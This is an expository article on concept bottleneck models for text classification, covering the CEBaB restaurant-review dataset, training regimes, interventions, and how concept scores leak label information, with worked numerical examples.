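# Concept bottleneck models for text classification: binary values, continuous embeddings and fuzzy rules

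## How a concept bottleneck classifies a text

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input in two steps. It first scores a short list of concepts, which are properties of the input that a person can name and check, and then computes the class from those scores alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be good food, good service, pleasant ambiance and an acceptable noise level, and the class might be a rating from one to five stars. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) worked out and named the general design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They applied it to knee x-rays and photographs of birds, and presented it as a revival of an earlier approach. Researchers had already classified faces and animals by named attributes in 2009, before end-to-end neural networks overtook such systems in accuracy. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) adapted the design to text in *Interpreting Pretrained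 Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*.

### From a text to a label

These text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network such as BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 that has been trained on a large body of general text. Developers then train it further on labelled examples of their own task. The network converts a text x into a vector z, a list of several hundred numbers, and a last layer converts z into the label y. The individual numbers in z have no assigned meaning, so if the model gives a restaurant review two stars, a developer can't tell from z whether the food or the service lowered the rating.

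A common remedy is to score each word's importance. Attention weights, which set how strongly the words of a text influence one another's representations, provide such scores, as do gradient-based methods. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, object that these methods only approximate the decision process, are often unreliable, and at best locate the influential words. For example, a high weight on "lobster" doesn't show whether the text praises the lobster or complains about it.

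Tan and colleagues insert a layer with one output per concept between z and y, so the path x → z → y becomes x → z → c → y. Koh and colleagues had resized an existing layer of their image networks to match the number of concepts. In a language model, z is much longer than the list of concepts, and Tan and colleagues argue that shrinking it directly would damage the representation of the text. They therefore leave z unchanged and compute c from it with a linear layer followed by a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

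In the notation of Koh and colleagues, the concept encoder g turns a text into k concept scores, the label predictor f turns those k scores into the class, and the prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The label predictor is usually small enough to inspect. In the text model it is a single linear layer, so each concept contributes its score multiplied by a weight. The concept encoder contains the whole language model and stays as opaque as before. Anyone can read the last step and check the few intermediate claims ("the service was bad") against the text. However, information that none of the concepts covers has no legitimate way to reach the label predictor. If a reviewer likes the food, the service, the room and the quiet but resents the bill, a model with only those four concepts can't properly represent the complaint about the bill.

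If the encoder is a linear layer on top of fixed features and the label predictor is also linear, with nothing between them, the two layers combine into an ordinary linear classifier, which defeats the purpose of the bottleneck. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that in image models built this way, replacing the concepts with random strings hardly changed the accuracy. A sigmoid between the two layers prevents them from combining, but the scores may still not measure the concepts they are named after.

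### CEBaB, a collection of edited restaurant reviews

Training a bottleneck requires texts with both concept and class labels, which few collections have. Work on text repeatedly uses CEBaB, the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built to compare explanation methods. Its most useful feature, a result of that purpose, is that it supplements the original reviews with rewritten versions that change one aspect of the meal and, as far as the editor could manage, keep everything else the same.

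The dataset began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to follow instructions, for example to make the food bad or to remove any opinion about the service. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Crowdworkers then labelled each text as positive, negative or unknown for four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), where "unknown" means that the text expresses no view on the concept. They also gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. Five people gave each label, and a label counts as settled when at least three of them agree. By that rule, 99% of the edits received the label that the instruction called for, and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating.

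An edit in the corpus can be as small as one word. "The food was average, but the service was terrible" has a majority rating of two stars, and changing "average" to "above average" raises it to three. For the original sentence, three of the five raters took "average" as negative about the food, one as positive and one as no opinion, so the food label is "negative" by a bare majority.

Coverage is also uneven. About 19% of the 14,065 texts with food labels are marked "unknown", compared with 62% of the 9,541 texts with noise labels. The collection has two training sets. One has 11,728 texts and includes the edits, while the other has 1,755 texts, with only one version from each family of related reviews. With the smaller set, a model cannot learn the effect of a concept just by comparing versions of the same review. Newer systems still use the collection. *CLMN* (2025), for example, uses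 a version of CEBaB enlarged with Yelp reviews.

### Training the two parts

Each training example consists of a text x, its concept labels c and its class y. Training therefore aims to reduce both the label loss, which measures how far the predicted class is from the true one, and the concept loss, which measures the same for each concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of reducing these losses.

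Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels. The label predictor then has to work in use with the encoder's imperfect scores, which it never encountered in training. Sequential training fits g in the same way but then trains f on the scores that g actually produces, so that f can adjust to the encoder's typical mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising over all training examples the sum

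L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where j runs over the concepts and the positive number λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer need not resemble the concepts at all; as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. The placement of λ varies between papers. De Santis and colleagues attach it to the label loss, and a large value there has the opposite effect.

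On the bird photographs, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. On the x-rays, all three regimes did about as well as the standard network or slightly better. The choice of regime matters more on text, where Tan and colleagues found that joint training gave better predictions of both labels and concepts on CEBaB and on IMDB film reviews. They suggest that the other two regimes freeze the language model once it has learned the concepts, whereas joint training lets it use its capacity for predicting both concepts and labels.

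Adding a bottleneck slightly reduced the accuracy of the three stronger networks. On CEBaB, BERT with a jointly trained bottleneck assigned the right star rating to 67.3% of the reviews, against 68.8% without one. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 71.0% for RoBERTa and from 66.7% to 64.0% for GPT-2. The three networks predicted the concepts with between 92% and 96% accuracy. An LSTM, an older and smaller network, improved from 40.6% to 56.5%. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can use concepts without losing accuracy. The LSTM's gain is weak support for that, because its baseline was so low and all three stronger networks lost some accuracy. It does fit the narrower claim that concept labels help a network that has little other information to use.

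In joint training, the label loss also changes the encoder, so a concept score can drift towards whatever helps predict the label. Accuracy figures do not show this drawback. The drift is one source of leakage, in which a concept's representation carries information about the label that the concept's name does not cover.

### One review, with numbers

Abraham and colleagues illustrate their labels with an invented review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, noise is unknown, and the overall rating is four stars. To follow such a text through a linear label predictor, let 0 stand for negative, 1 for positive and 0.5 for unknown. Weights can come from CEBaB itself. Changing a concept from negative to positive raised the star rating by 1.84 on average for food, 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. With a constant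 of 0.765, which gives exactly three stars to a review that mentions none of the four, the equation is

stars = 0.765 + 1.84 · food + 0.98 · service + 0.93 · ambiance + 0.72 · noise.

(A trained classifier would learn its own weights. It would normally have one such equation for each star level and choose the level with the highest result.) Now suppose the encoder scores three of the concepts well but gives the service 0.85, perhaps because of the enthusiastic opening.

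| Concept | Weight | Predicted score | Contribution | Score after correction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 0.95 | 1.748 | 0.95 | 1.748 |
| Service | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.833 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.837 | 0.90 | 0.837 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.360 | 0.50 | 0.360 |
| Constant | | | 0.765 | | 0.765 |
| **Stars** | | | **4.543** | | **3.710** |

The first result rounds to five stars, but the correct rating is four. Anyone who has read the review can see that the service score in the third column is wrong, set it to 0 and add up again, which lowers the rating to four. This is an intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the correct one, and recomputes the label without changing the other concept values or retraining the model. In a linear predictor, the effect is the weight times the change in the score, here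 0.98 × 0.85.

The example also shows a limit of the scale, which puts unmentioned service at 0.5, halfway between negative and positive. In diners' ratings, unmentioned service is closer to positive. In Abraham and colleagues' illustration, the same review with no mention of the waiter earns five stars, but the equation gives 4.2. On average in CEBaB, changing service from negative to unmentioned raised the rating by 0.91 stars, nearly as much as changing it from negative to positive.

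### What interventions do in practice

Koh and colleagues ran interventions in which an oracle supplied the true concept values. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. When they corrected all ten, the independently trained model performed best, as expected, since its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with λ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the correct concepts, because its label predictor had adapted to scores that no longer matched the concepts.

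The operation is harder when f does not receive values between 0 and 1. In the sequential and joint bird classifiers, f receives logits, the unbounded numbers that a sigmoid would turn into probabilities, and no logit obviously corresponds to "true". Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training logits for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. Tan and colleagues used the same percentiles for negative and positive, and the 50th for unknown. On CEBaB, accuracy rose substantially as an oracle corrected more concepts and fell as random values replaced them, which is at least some evidence that the label predictor depends on the concept scores.

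An intervention changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling would not cure the patient. An intervention also reliably replaces a concept's influence only if the text affects the prediction through the concept values alone. Otherwise, the model may take in the same concept again directly from the text.

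### Faithful and plausible explanations

A table of contributions like the one above is easy to accept as an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind a prediction, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. They imagine a system that highlights the supposedly important words of a text, but actually picks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking displays and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and cannot establish its faithfulness. They also argue that models supposedly interpretable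 by design should have that claim verified.

A concept bottleneck passes half of this test by construction. The products in the table add up to the rating, so the arithmetic is a faithful account of the last step. But the number in the "service" row may not reflect a judgement about the service. If the encoder had learned to raise that number for any enthusiastic review, the statement that good service added 0.83 stars would be plausible but false, even though the sum was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found and ask for a graded measure instead. There is still no agreement on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

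The form in which the encoder passes on a concept determines how much information the concept can carry beyond its name. A hard value is a score rounded to 0 or 1, or to one of a few named states, before it reaches the label predictor. A soft score is not rounded, so 0.55 and 0.95 remain different. A concept embedding is a vector of many numbers for one concept in one text. Its individual entries have no readable meaning, as De Santis and colleagues point out, whereas a score of 0.7 for "side effects" has one.

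## What a binary value discards and what a soft score adds

Suppose one restaurant review calls the food "decent" and another calls it "outstanding". Both reviewers liked the food, so the hard value is 1 in both cases. Suppose also that "decent" reviews carry three stars and "outstanding" reviews five, that the two kinds are equally common, and that they have the same hard values for every other concept. A label predictor that receives only these values has to give all the reviews the same rating, so it can be right for at most half of them. A larger label predictor would have the same limit, because its input would still be identical for both kinds of review.

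Without rounding, the encoder might pass on 0.62 for "decent" and 0.97 for "outstanding". Any threshold between the two scores, such as 0.8, separates the reviews perfectly. In information theory, one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The soft score adds one bit here because it distinguishes a three-star review from a five-star one, which the hard value does not.

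A label predictor may use only part of that bit. In the linear equation for the lobster review, food had a weight of 1.84, so a 0.35 difference in the food score changes the predicted rating by only 0.64 stars, although the reviews are two stars apart. A larger weight, or a predictor that can apply a threshold, would recover the rest.

### What the extra bit is about

Ideally, the score expresses degree. "Outstanding" is stronger praise than "decent". That strength is part of what "good food" means, and a reader can check it against the text.

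However, annotators usually mark a concept only as present or absent, not by degree, and the concept loss trains the encoder to estimate the probability of that mark. A score of 0.62 is therefore most directly a measure of the encoder's confidence, an estimate that about six in ten such reviews have a positive food label. Confidence often rises and falls with degree, since people disagree most about lukewarm wording, as the CEBaB raters did about "average" food. But confidence can also be low when the praise is strong. "I would sell my car for that lobster" might score 0.62 because the training data contained nothing like it, although the praise is clear to a human reader. The label predictor would then treat an ecstatic review as a lukewarm one.

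The score may also carry unrelated information. Suppose an encoder gives outstanding food 0.97 when the reviewer is happy with the bill and 0.90 when the reviewer resents it. Both scores round to 1, so the encoder's accuracy on the food concept is perfect. But the label predictor can use the difference to take off a star for the price, and the explanation will attribute that lost star to the food. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) calls this leakage and points out that even accurate concepts can suffer from it. In its example, which uses photographs of celebrities, the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model recognise men.

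A soft score for "good food" can reflect how good the food was, confidence in that judgment, and the reviewer's annoyance about the bill. Only the first matches the concept's name, but the model combines them in a single number that doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Defining and measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage by comparing soft scores with hard values. It is the information about the label that the soft scores supply and the hard values do not:

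leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the label, c the hard values and ĉ the soft scores. H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about y once the quantities after the bar are known. In the restaurant example, H(y | c) is 1 because two ratings remain equally likely, and H(y | ĉ, c) is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit.

The definition is precise but broad. It counts as leakage both the information that separates "decent" from "outstanding" and a hidden complaint about the bill, although readers would object only to the complaint. High leakage is therefore a reason to check what the scores encode, but does not by itself show that they encode something improper. Hard values have no leakage by definition, which is reasonable if the encoder has learned only from concept labels. But if the label loss has pushed a score across the threshold, the hard value can be wrong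 in a way that helps the prediction.

To find where leakage occurs, Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees as label predictors. A decision tree asks one yes-or-no question after another about the concepts until it reaches a leaf, where it assigns a class. Training one tree on hard values and another on soft scores would not help much, since the two trees might ask quite different questions. The method instead extends a single tree:

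1. Train the concept encoder and, separately, a tree on the true binary concepts. A minimum number of examples per leaf stops the tree from splitting them ever more finely.
2. For the examples in each leaf, replace the concepts used on the way to that leaf by their soft scores and leave the other concepts binary. Then try to grow a further tree from the leaf, with the same minimum number of examples.
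3. Attach any new branches to the original tree, and record how much each new split reduces the uncertainty about the label.

The original tree had already stopped splitting, so any new split must use information from the soft scores. For example, a leaf might hold 100 reviews that praise both food and service, half with three stars and half with five, which gives it an entropy of 1 bit. If splitting at a food score of 0.8 produces two groups of 50, each with 40 reviews of one rating and 10 of the other, the entropy of each group is 0.72 bits. The split reduces entropy by 0.28 bits and raises accuracy in that leaf from 50% to 80%.

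Ragkousis and Parbhoo demonstrated the method on images of the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, with length, thickness and width as concepts. The hard tree had fifteen leaves, and soft scores from a separately trained encoder extended three of them. A split on the score for "large length" gave the largest gain, 0.230 bits, and raised accuracy in that leaf from 45% to 58%. The other twelve leaves did not change, so a user could rely on their rules without worrying about leakage. The merged tree becomes hard to read on large datasets, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest inspecting individual paths instead.

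Debole and colleagues measure leakage with a score called LEAK. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train one linear classifier on the true values of the weakest concept and another on its predicted scores, and repeat this with the two weakest, the three weakest and so on. Weak concepts should predict the label badly, so if the classifier trained on predicted scores does better than the one trained on true values, the scores must contain information beyond those values. LEAK averages the gains from using predicted scores, counting negative ones as zero, and divides by the largest possible average. For example, suppose there are two concepts, and the classifiers trained on true values reach F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.5 and then 0.8, while those trained on predicted scores reach 0.7 and then 0.8.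 The average gain is 0.1, the largest possible average is 0.35, and LEAK is 0.29.

LEAK starts from true concept values, so it can also detect a hard value that is wrong about the concept but helps predict the label. However, ordinary encoder errors lower the performance of the predicted scores, which can cancel out a leak that raises it by the same amount.

### High accuracy from concepts that say nothing

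*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) in which any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and the model should have done no better than chance. With soft scores, it was right about 69% of the time.

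The experiment used sequential training, in which the encoder never sees the odd-or-even labels. The encoder learned to predict "no" for both questions, but its scores differed slightly between digits, and the label predictor learned to use those differences. Leakage can therefore occur even when the encoder hasn't been trained to pass on information about the labels.

Lockhart and colleagues showed how this happens with four artificial clouds of points, which they called "blobs". The clouds lie around the coordinates (−1, −2), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The concept is false for the two lower clouds and true for the two upper ones. In each pair, one cloud has label 0 and the other has label 1, so the concept doesn't help predict the label. But the two clouds in each pair lie at different distances from the boundary between "false" and "true". If the encoder used only the height of a point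 and passed it through a sigmoid, the centres of the four clouds would score 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. These scores identify each cloud and therefore its label, but rounding them to 0, 0, 1 and 1 removes that information.

Lockhart and colleagues predicted each point's label by taking the majority label among the three training points with the closest concept scores. The table shows this method's average accuracy on the blobs, two variants of the blobs and the digit task.

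| Data | What the true concepts reveal about the label | Hard values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | Nothing | 0.495 | 0.856 |
| Blobs with a concept that is always false | Nothing | 0.474 | 0.981 |
| Odd or even digits, without 3s and 4s | Nothing | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Odd or even digits, with 3s and 4s | The answer for 3s and 4s | 0.596 | 0.642 |
| Overlapping blobs | Label 0 where the concept is undecidable | 0.519 | 0.997 |

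We can check the fourth row with simple arithmetic. A model that recognises only 3s and 4s should get those two digits right and guess the other eight, for an accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With hard values, the model reached almost exactly that. With soft scores, it reached about four points more than its concepts can justify.

The last row supports using soft scores. Lockhart and colleagues placed the two clouds with label 0 on top of each other, so nobody could tell whether the concept holds for a point there. The encoder's uncertainty is then a good sign of label 0, and rounding removes it. Something similar could easily happen in reviews, because a text that leaves readers unsure whether the service was good or bad is probably not a five-star review. Whether to call this leakage is partly a matter of taste, since the information is about the concept, but about how clearly the text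 expresses it rather than whether it applies.

### Joint training and missing concepts

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each concept's representation to contain enough information to predict that concept, but it doesn't limit what else the representation contains, so a representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy it. In tests on rendered images of simple objects, ordinary bottlenecks even retained information that was useless for the label. When the task was to name an object's shape, the representation removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, compared with about two fifths for a network without concepts.

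Sequential training keeps such remnants by accident. Joint training encourages the encoder to add more, because the label loss also shapes the concept scores. The concept loss for a positive concept is the negative natural logarithm of its score, so when the encoder lowers its food score from 0.97 to 0.90 because a reviewer resents the bill, the concept loss rises by 0.07. With a λ of 0.1, the weighted increase is less than 0.01. If the lower score settles a fifty-fifty choice between two ratings, it can reduce the label loss by 0.69, so the total loss falls.

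Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured the effect in the example with three digits. Six of the fifteen leaves gained new branches with jointly trained scores, compared with three with separately trained scores. The leaf that had gained 0.230 bits from separately trained scores gained 0.968 bits from jointly trained ones, and its accuracy rose to 81%. Three equally likely digits have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so a single concept score provided most of the information needed to identify the digit.

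Their results for a larger set of digits show a stronger effect. The concepts were six measurements, such as thickness and slant, each sorted into small, medium or large. A small neural label predictor recognised 46% of the digits from hard values and 52% from the soft scores of a sequentially trained encoder. Joint training with λ at 0.1 raised this to 98%, close to the almost perfect result of a network without concepts. Concept accuracy fell from 90% to 83%, so the gain can't have come from measuring the digits better. Raising λ to 100 restored the concept accuracy but reduced label accuracy to 56%. Many comparisons of bottlenecks use only label accuracy, which would make the leakiest model here appear to be the best.

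Leakage also depends on how completely the concepts determine the label. Under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, it can never exceed H(y | c), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hard concept values are known. If the concepts determine the label completely, both are zero. Every missing concept raises the limit and increases the incentive for leakage in joint training. Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested this on bird photographs by adding concepts group by group, and the total gain from leaky splits fell as the set became more complete. With few concepts, the hard tree was small, and splits on soft scores extended more of its leaves.

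A concept set for reviews is obviously incomplete if it lacks a concept such as price, but it can also be incomplete because its values are too coarse. In the opening example, the annotators labelled "good food" correctly, but two values were not enough to describe what the reviewers thought of the food. If the annotators had chosen between "poor", "decent" and "outstanding", a hard value would have preserved the degree, and leakage would have added nothing. However, this would take more labelling work, and the annotators would probably disagree more.

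### Rounding, calibration and an explicit penalty

Rounding is the simplest remedy and, under the definition above, removes all leakage through the scores themselves. It has no effect on a side path, and concept embeddings leave more room for leakage than a single score does. Rounding also lowers accuracy. On bird photographs with 45 concepts, Ragkousis and Parbhoo's decision tree identified 46.5% of the birds from hard values and 55.6% from soft scores. When the task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die, the figures were 81.7% and 83.1%. Part of these differences may come from training, since the soft-score tree learned from the encoder's predictions and the hard one from true concepts. Their mixed tree, which uses soft scores only below the leaves of the hard tree, reached 47.4% and 82.1%. It recovered little of the lost accuracy on the birds, but it does show which predictions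 depend on soft scores.

Rounding also makes the explanation change abruptly when a score crosses 0.5. In the restaurant equation, raising the food score from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the rating by 0.04 stars without rounding and by 1.84 stars with it.

Lockhart and colleagues tried to round without losing the encoder's uncertainty. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network, usually only during training. With Monte-Carlo dropout, the encoder also does this after training and scores the same input many times. They rounded each score to zero or one and then averaged the results, so a concept's value became the share of scores that rounded to one. Accuracy on the original blobs stayed at chance (0.497), as it should. On the overlapping blobs it rose from 0.519 to 0.952, so most of the useful uncertainty survived. Rounding before averaging matters, because averaging the unrounded scores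 left accuracy on the original blobs at 0.837.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from artificial data with one concept. In another variant, where two clouds overlapped only slightly, the votes reached 0.595, compared with 0.486 for hard values and 0.995 for soft scores. The share of votes is also a graded number, and near the boundary it still gives some indication of where an input lies. The method also has to run the encoder repeatedly for every text.

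Calibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 should have the concept. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate the scores of their separately trained encoder before growing the additional branches, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. This makes the resulting rules easier to understand. For example, the hard tree cannot distinguish two woodpecker species, but a new branch separates them by whether the encoder gives a solid breast pattern a probability of at least 70%. They leave jointly trained scores uncalibrated because, they argue, those scores no longer represent the encoder's confidence.

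Calibration does not remove leakage, however. Platt scaling, the usual method for a binary concept, passes every score through a fitted, rising S-shaped curve. The curve changes the scores but keeps their order, so a new threshold can still separate any scores that a threshold could separate before. If 0.97 stood for a fair bill and 0.90 for a resented one, the calibrated scores still distinguish the two. Calibration makes it defensible to read the score as confidence, provided that the score does contain confidence.

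The Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model of Almudévar and colleagues addresses leakage during training by adding an information-bottleneck penalty, which discourages each concept's representation from carrying information that the concept's true value does not determine. For a binary concept, the representation is one unbounded number with a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the number and its target, scaled by a factor γ. Encoding resentment of the bill by placing some reviews at 2.5 instead of 3 would therefore increase the penalty. Random noise added to the number during training also makes such small differences harder to exploit.

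To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues left some image properties out of the concept list and trained classifiers to predict them, once from the true concepts alone and once with the representation added. "Hidden information" in the following table is the percentage of the uncertainty about these properties that the representation removed.

| Images | Hidden information, ordinary bottleneck | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Label accuracy, strongest penalty |
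|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm and objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On Shapes3D, label accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. Two other designs, which round the concepts after computing the representation, reached 29.7%. The similar results suggest that the concepts themselves supported only about 30% accuracy and that leakage supplied the other 70 points. Concept accuracy hardly changed under the penalty, staying at 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds.

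Results on the CIFAR-10 photographs are less encouraging. Even the strongest penalty removed almost none of the hidden information, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. Reviews also vary a lot, so they may pose the same difficulty. The measure covers only the properties that the researchers chose to withhold, so it can miss other hidden information. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured hidden information fell to 2.5%, yet label accuracy remained at 100%, far above what the concepts can explain, so the label predictor was still receiving other information.

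In the opening example, the penalty also removes the difference in degree between "decent" and "outstanding". Both have the label "good food", so the penalty draws their scores towards 3, and as it gets stronger the model approaches one with rounded scores. The other information in the soft scores disappears too. The difference in degree would survive if annotators had graded the food on a scale, because the target for a continuous concept moves in proportion to its true value.

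In return, interventions have a clearer meaning, because the inserted value is the target itself, 3 or −3, whereas Koh and colleagues had to use percentiles from the training data. On the three photograph datasets, correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck sometimes increased the error, presumably because the correction also overwrote leaked information that the label predictor relied on. With a weak or medium penalty, corrections generally helped more than in the other designs, except on AwA2, where all the models leaked little and behaved alike.

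Debole and colleagues note that it is not yet clear whether leakage should always be avoided, since in some settings it has made models more robust to interventions. A developer who only wants good ratings may reasonably keep it. The case against leakage is strongest where people will read the contributions as reasons.

### Binary and continuous bottlenecks compared

Two works from 2026 compare ways of passing on concept values. Both use images, so their results can only suggest what to expect from text.

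Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, varied the threshold below which a bird classifier ignores a concept. At a threshold of 0.0001, which lets nearly all 312 concepts through, accuracy was 81.1%, but precision, the share of active concepts that annotators had confirmed, was only 11%. Accuracy fell to 61.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 15.4% at 0.9, while precision rose to 65% and 88%. Concepts above the threshold kept their continuous scores, so this is not a clean test of binary values. But it shows how much of the accuracy depended on low scores, which a reader would take to mean that the concept is absent. Some of those scores may reflect real doubt about a concept that is hard to see, so the lost accuracy can't all be counted as leakage.

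Panousis and Marcos also found that a model could classify well with inaccurate concept scores. One of their models took its scores from CLIP, a general model that matches images with text and that recognised the bird concepts little better than chance. It classified 76.6% of the birds correctly, with a concept precision of 15%. A model with an encoder trained to recognise the concepts classified 69.6% correctly, with a concept precision of 53%. They read such mismatches as a sign of leakage-like behaviour, in which the model uses a score because it helps classification, whether or not it reflects the named concept.

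Their Clarity measure is meant to expose this. It is the harmonic mean of label accuracy, precision and sparsity (the share of inactive concepts), so a low value for any of the three lowers the result. Their best model scores 0.717, compared with 0.635 for an ordinary bottleneck with a threshold of 0.5. However, 0.635 matches the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision alone. Including sparsity raises the ordinary bottleneck's score to 0.711, almost the same as the best model's.

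Fifty people also looked at the active concepts for 30 images each and judged whether the model had classified the image correctly. Across eight models, their average trust correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone and −0.47 with accuracy. Eight models are too few to establish that Clarity is better than precision alone. Trust measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, so the study shows that people prefer explanations with correct concepts but does not show that those explanations are faithful.

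*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes the more direct comparison, testing the same method with discrete concepts, which are either active or inactive, and with continuous ones. The method takes a large pool of unnamed features that a network has extracted from images and adds them to the bottleneck one at a time, until the bottleneck performs about as well as an unrestricted "teacher" network. The features are named afterwards. The paper also applies the method to text, but this comparison used six image collections.

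| Images | Concepts needed, discrete | Concepts needed, continuous | Accuracy relative to teacher, discrete | Accuracy relative to teacher, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 90 | 34 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 89 | 37 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 141 | 110 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 79 | 76 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 335 | 166 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
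| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 465 | 447 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

The continuous version needed fewer concepts on every collection and was more accurate on all but the dog breeds. The reduction in concepts is large on three collections, but on the other three it is within or close to the variation between repeated runs. A discrete bottleneck can therefore often match a continuous one, but it may need two or three times as many concepts. This gives the reader more to read, which weakens the usual assumption that binary values are easier to follow.

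The comparison does not show why one continuous concept can replace several discrete ones. Its value may express degree, such as the difference between "decent" and "outstanding", or it may carry information that the concept's name does not cover, which is called leakage. Either would reduce the number of concepts needed. Stammer and colleagues argue that using a single non-negative number per concept limits leakage and that discrete values can reduce it further. Their comparison measures the number of concepts, the accuracy and the consistency of the images that activate each concept, but none of these measures can distinguish degree from leakage.

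## How text systems have obtained and encoded their concepts

CEBaB's human labels cover only four concepts in restaurant reviews. A developer who wants a bottleneck for news stories or legal contracts has to choose the concepts, label thousands of texts for them and train an encoder on the labels. Since 2023, developers have used large language models such as ChatGPT for much of this work. Their systems differ in how much of the work the language model does and in what kind of number the label predictor receives.

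### ChatGPT labels mixed with human ones

Tan and colleagues call their models concept-bottleneck-enabled pretrained language models (CBE-PLMs). The basic version learns only from human labels. An extended training method, C3M, adds labels from ChatGPT. They first show ChatGPT the human-chosen concepts and ask for more of the same kind. They then give it a few solved examples and have it label every text as positive, negative or unknown for each concept. These texts include both those that people have already labelled and a larger unlabelled pool.

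*CLMN* uses an enlarged version of CEBaB that includes Yelp reviews. These reviews come with star ratings, but not with labels for whether the reviewer was positive or negative about the food, the service or the noise. Under C3M, ChatGPT supplies those labels. High concept accuracy on these reviews would therefore show agreement with ChatGPT, and only indirectly with human readers.

ChatGPT's labels are noisier than human ones, so Tan and colleagues blend training examples instead of trusting all labels equally. Their concept-level mixup works on pairs of texts:

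1. Take one text with human labels, and a second text at random from the whole enlarged collection.
2. Draw a random weight between 0.5 and 1 for the first text. The second gets the remainder.
3. Average the two texts' vectors z, their concept labels and their class labels with these weights, and train on the result as if it were one text.

Suppose the first text has a weight of 0.8 and a person has marked its service as negative (0), while ChatGPT has marked the service in the second text as positive (1). The blended target is 0.2. If ChatGPT was wrong, the target should have been 0, so mixup has reduced an error of 1 to 0.2. Mixup can reduce ChatGPT's errors in this way only for the original concepts, because neither text has a human label for the concepts that ChatGPT added, and mixup then averages two ChatGPT labels.

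The label predictor takes its input from the trained encoder, never from ChatGPT's answers. For a new text, the encoder gives it one unrounded number between 0 and 1 for each concept. The concept labels treat "unknown" as a separate state, but the encoder's output represents it only as the middle of the scale.

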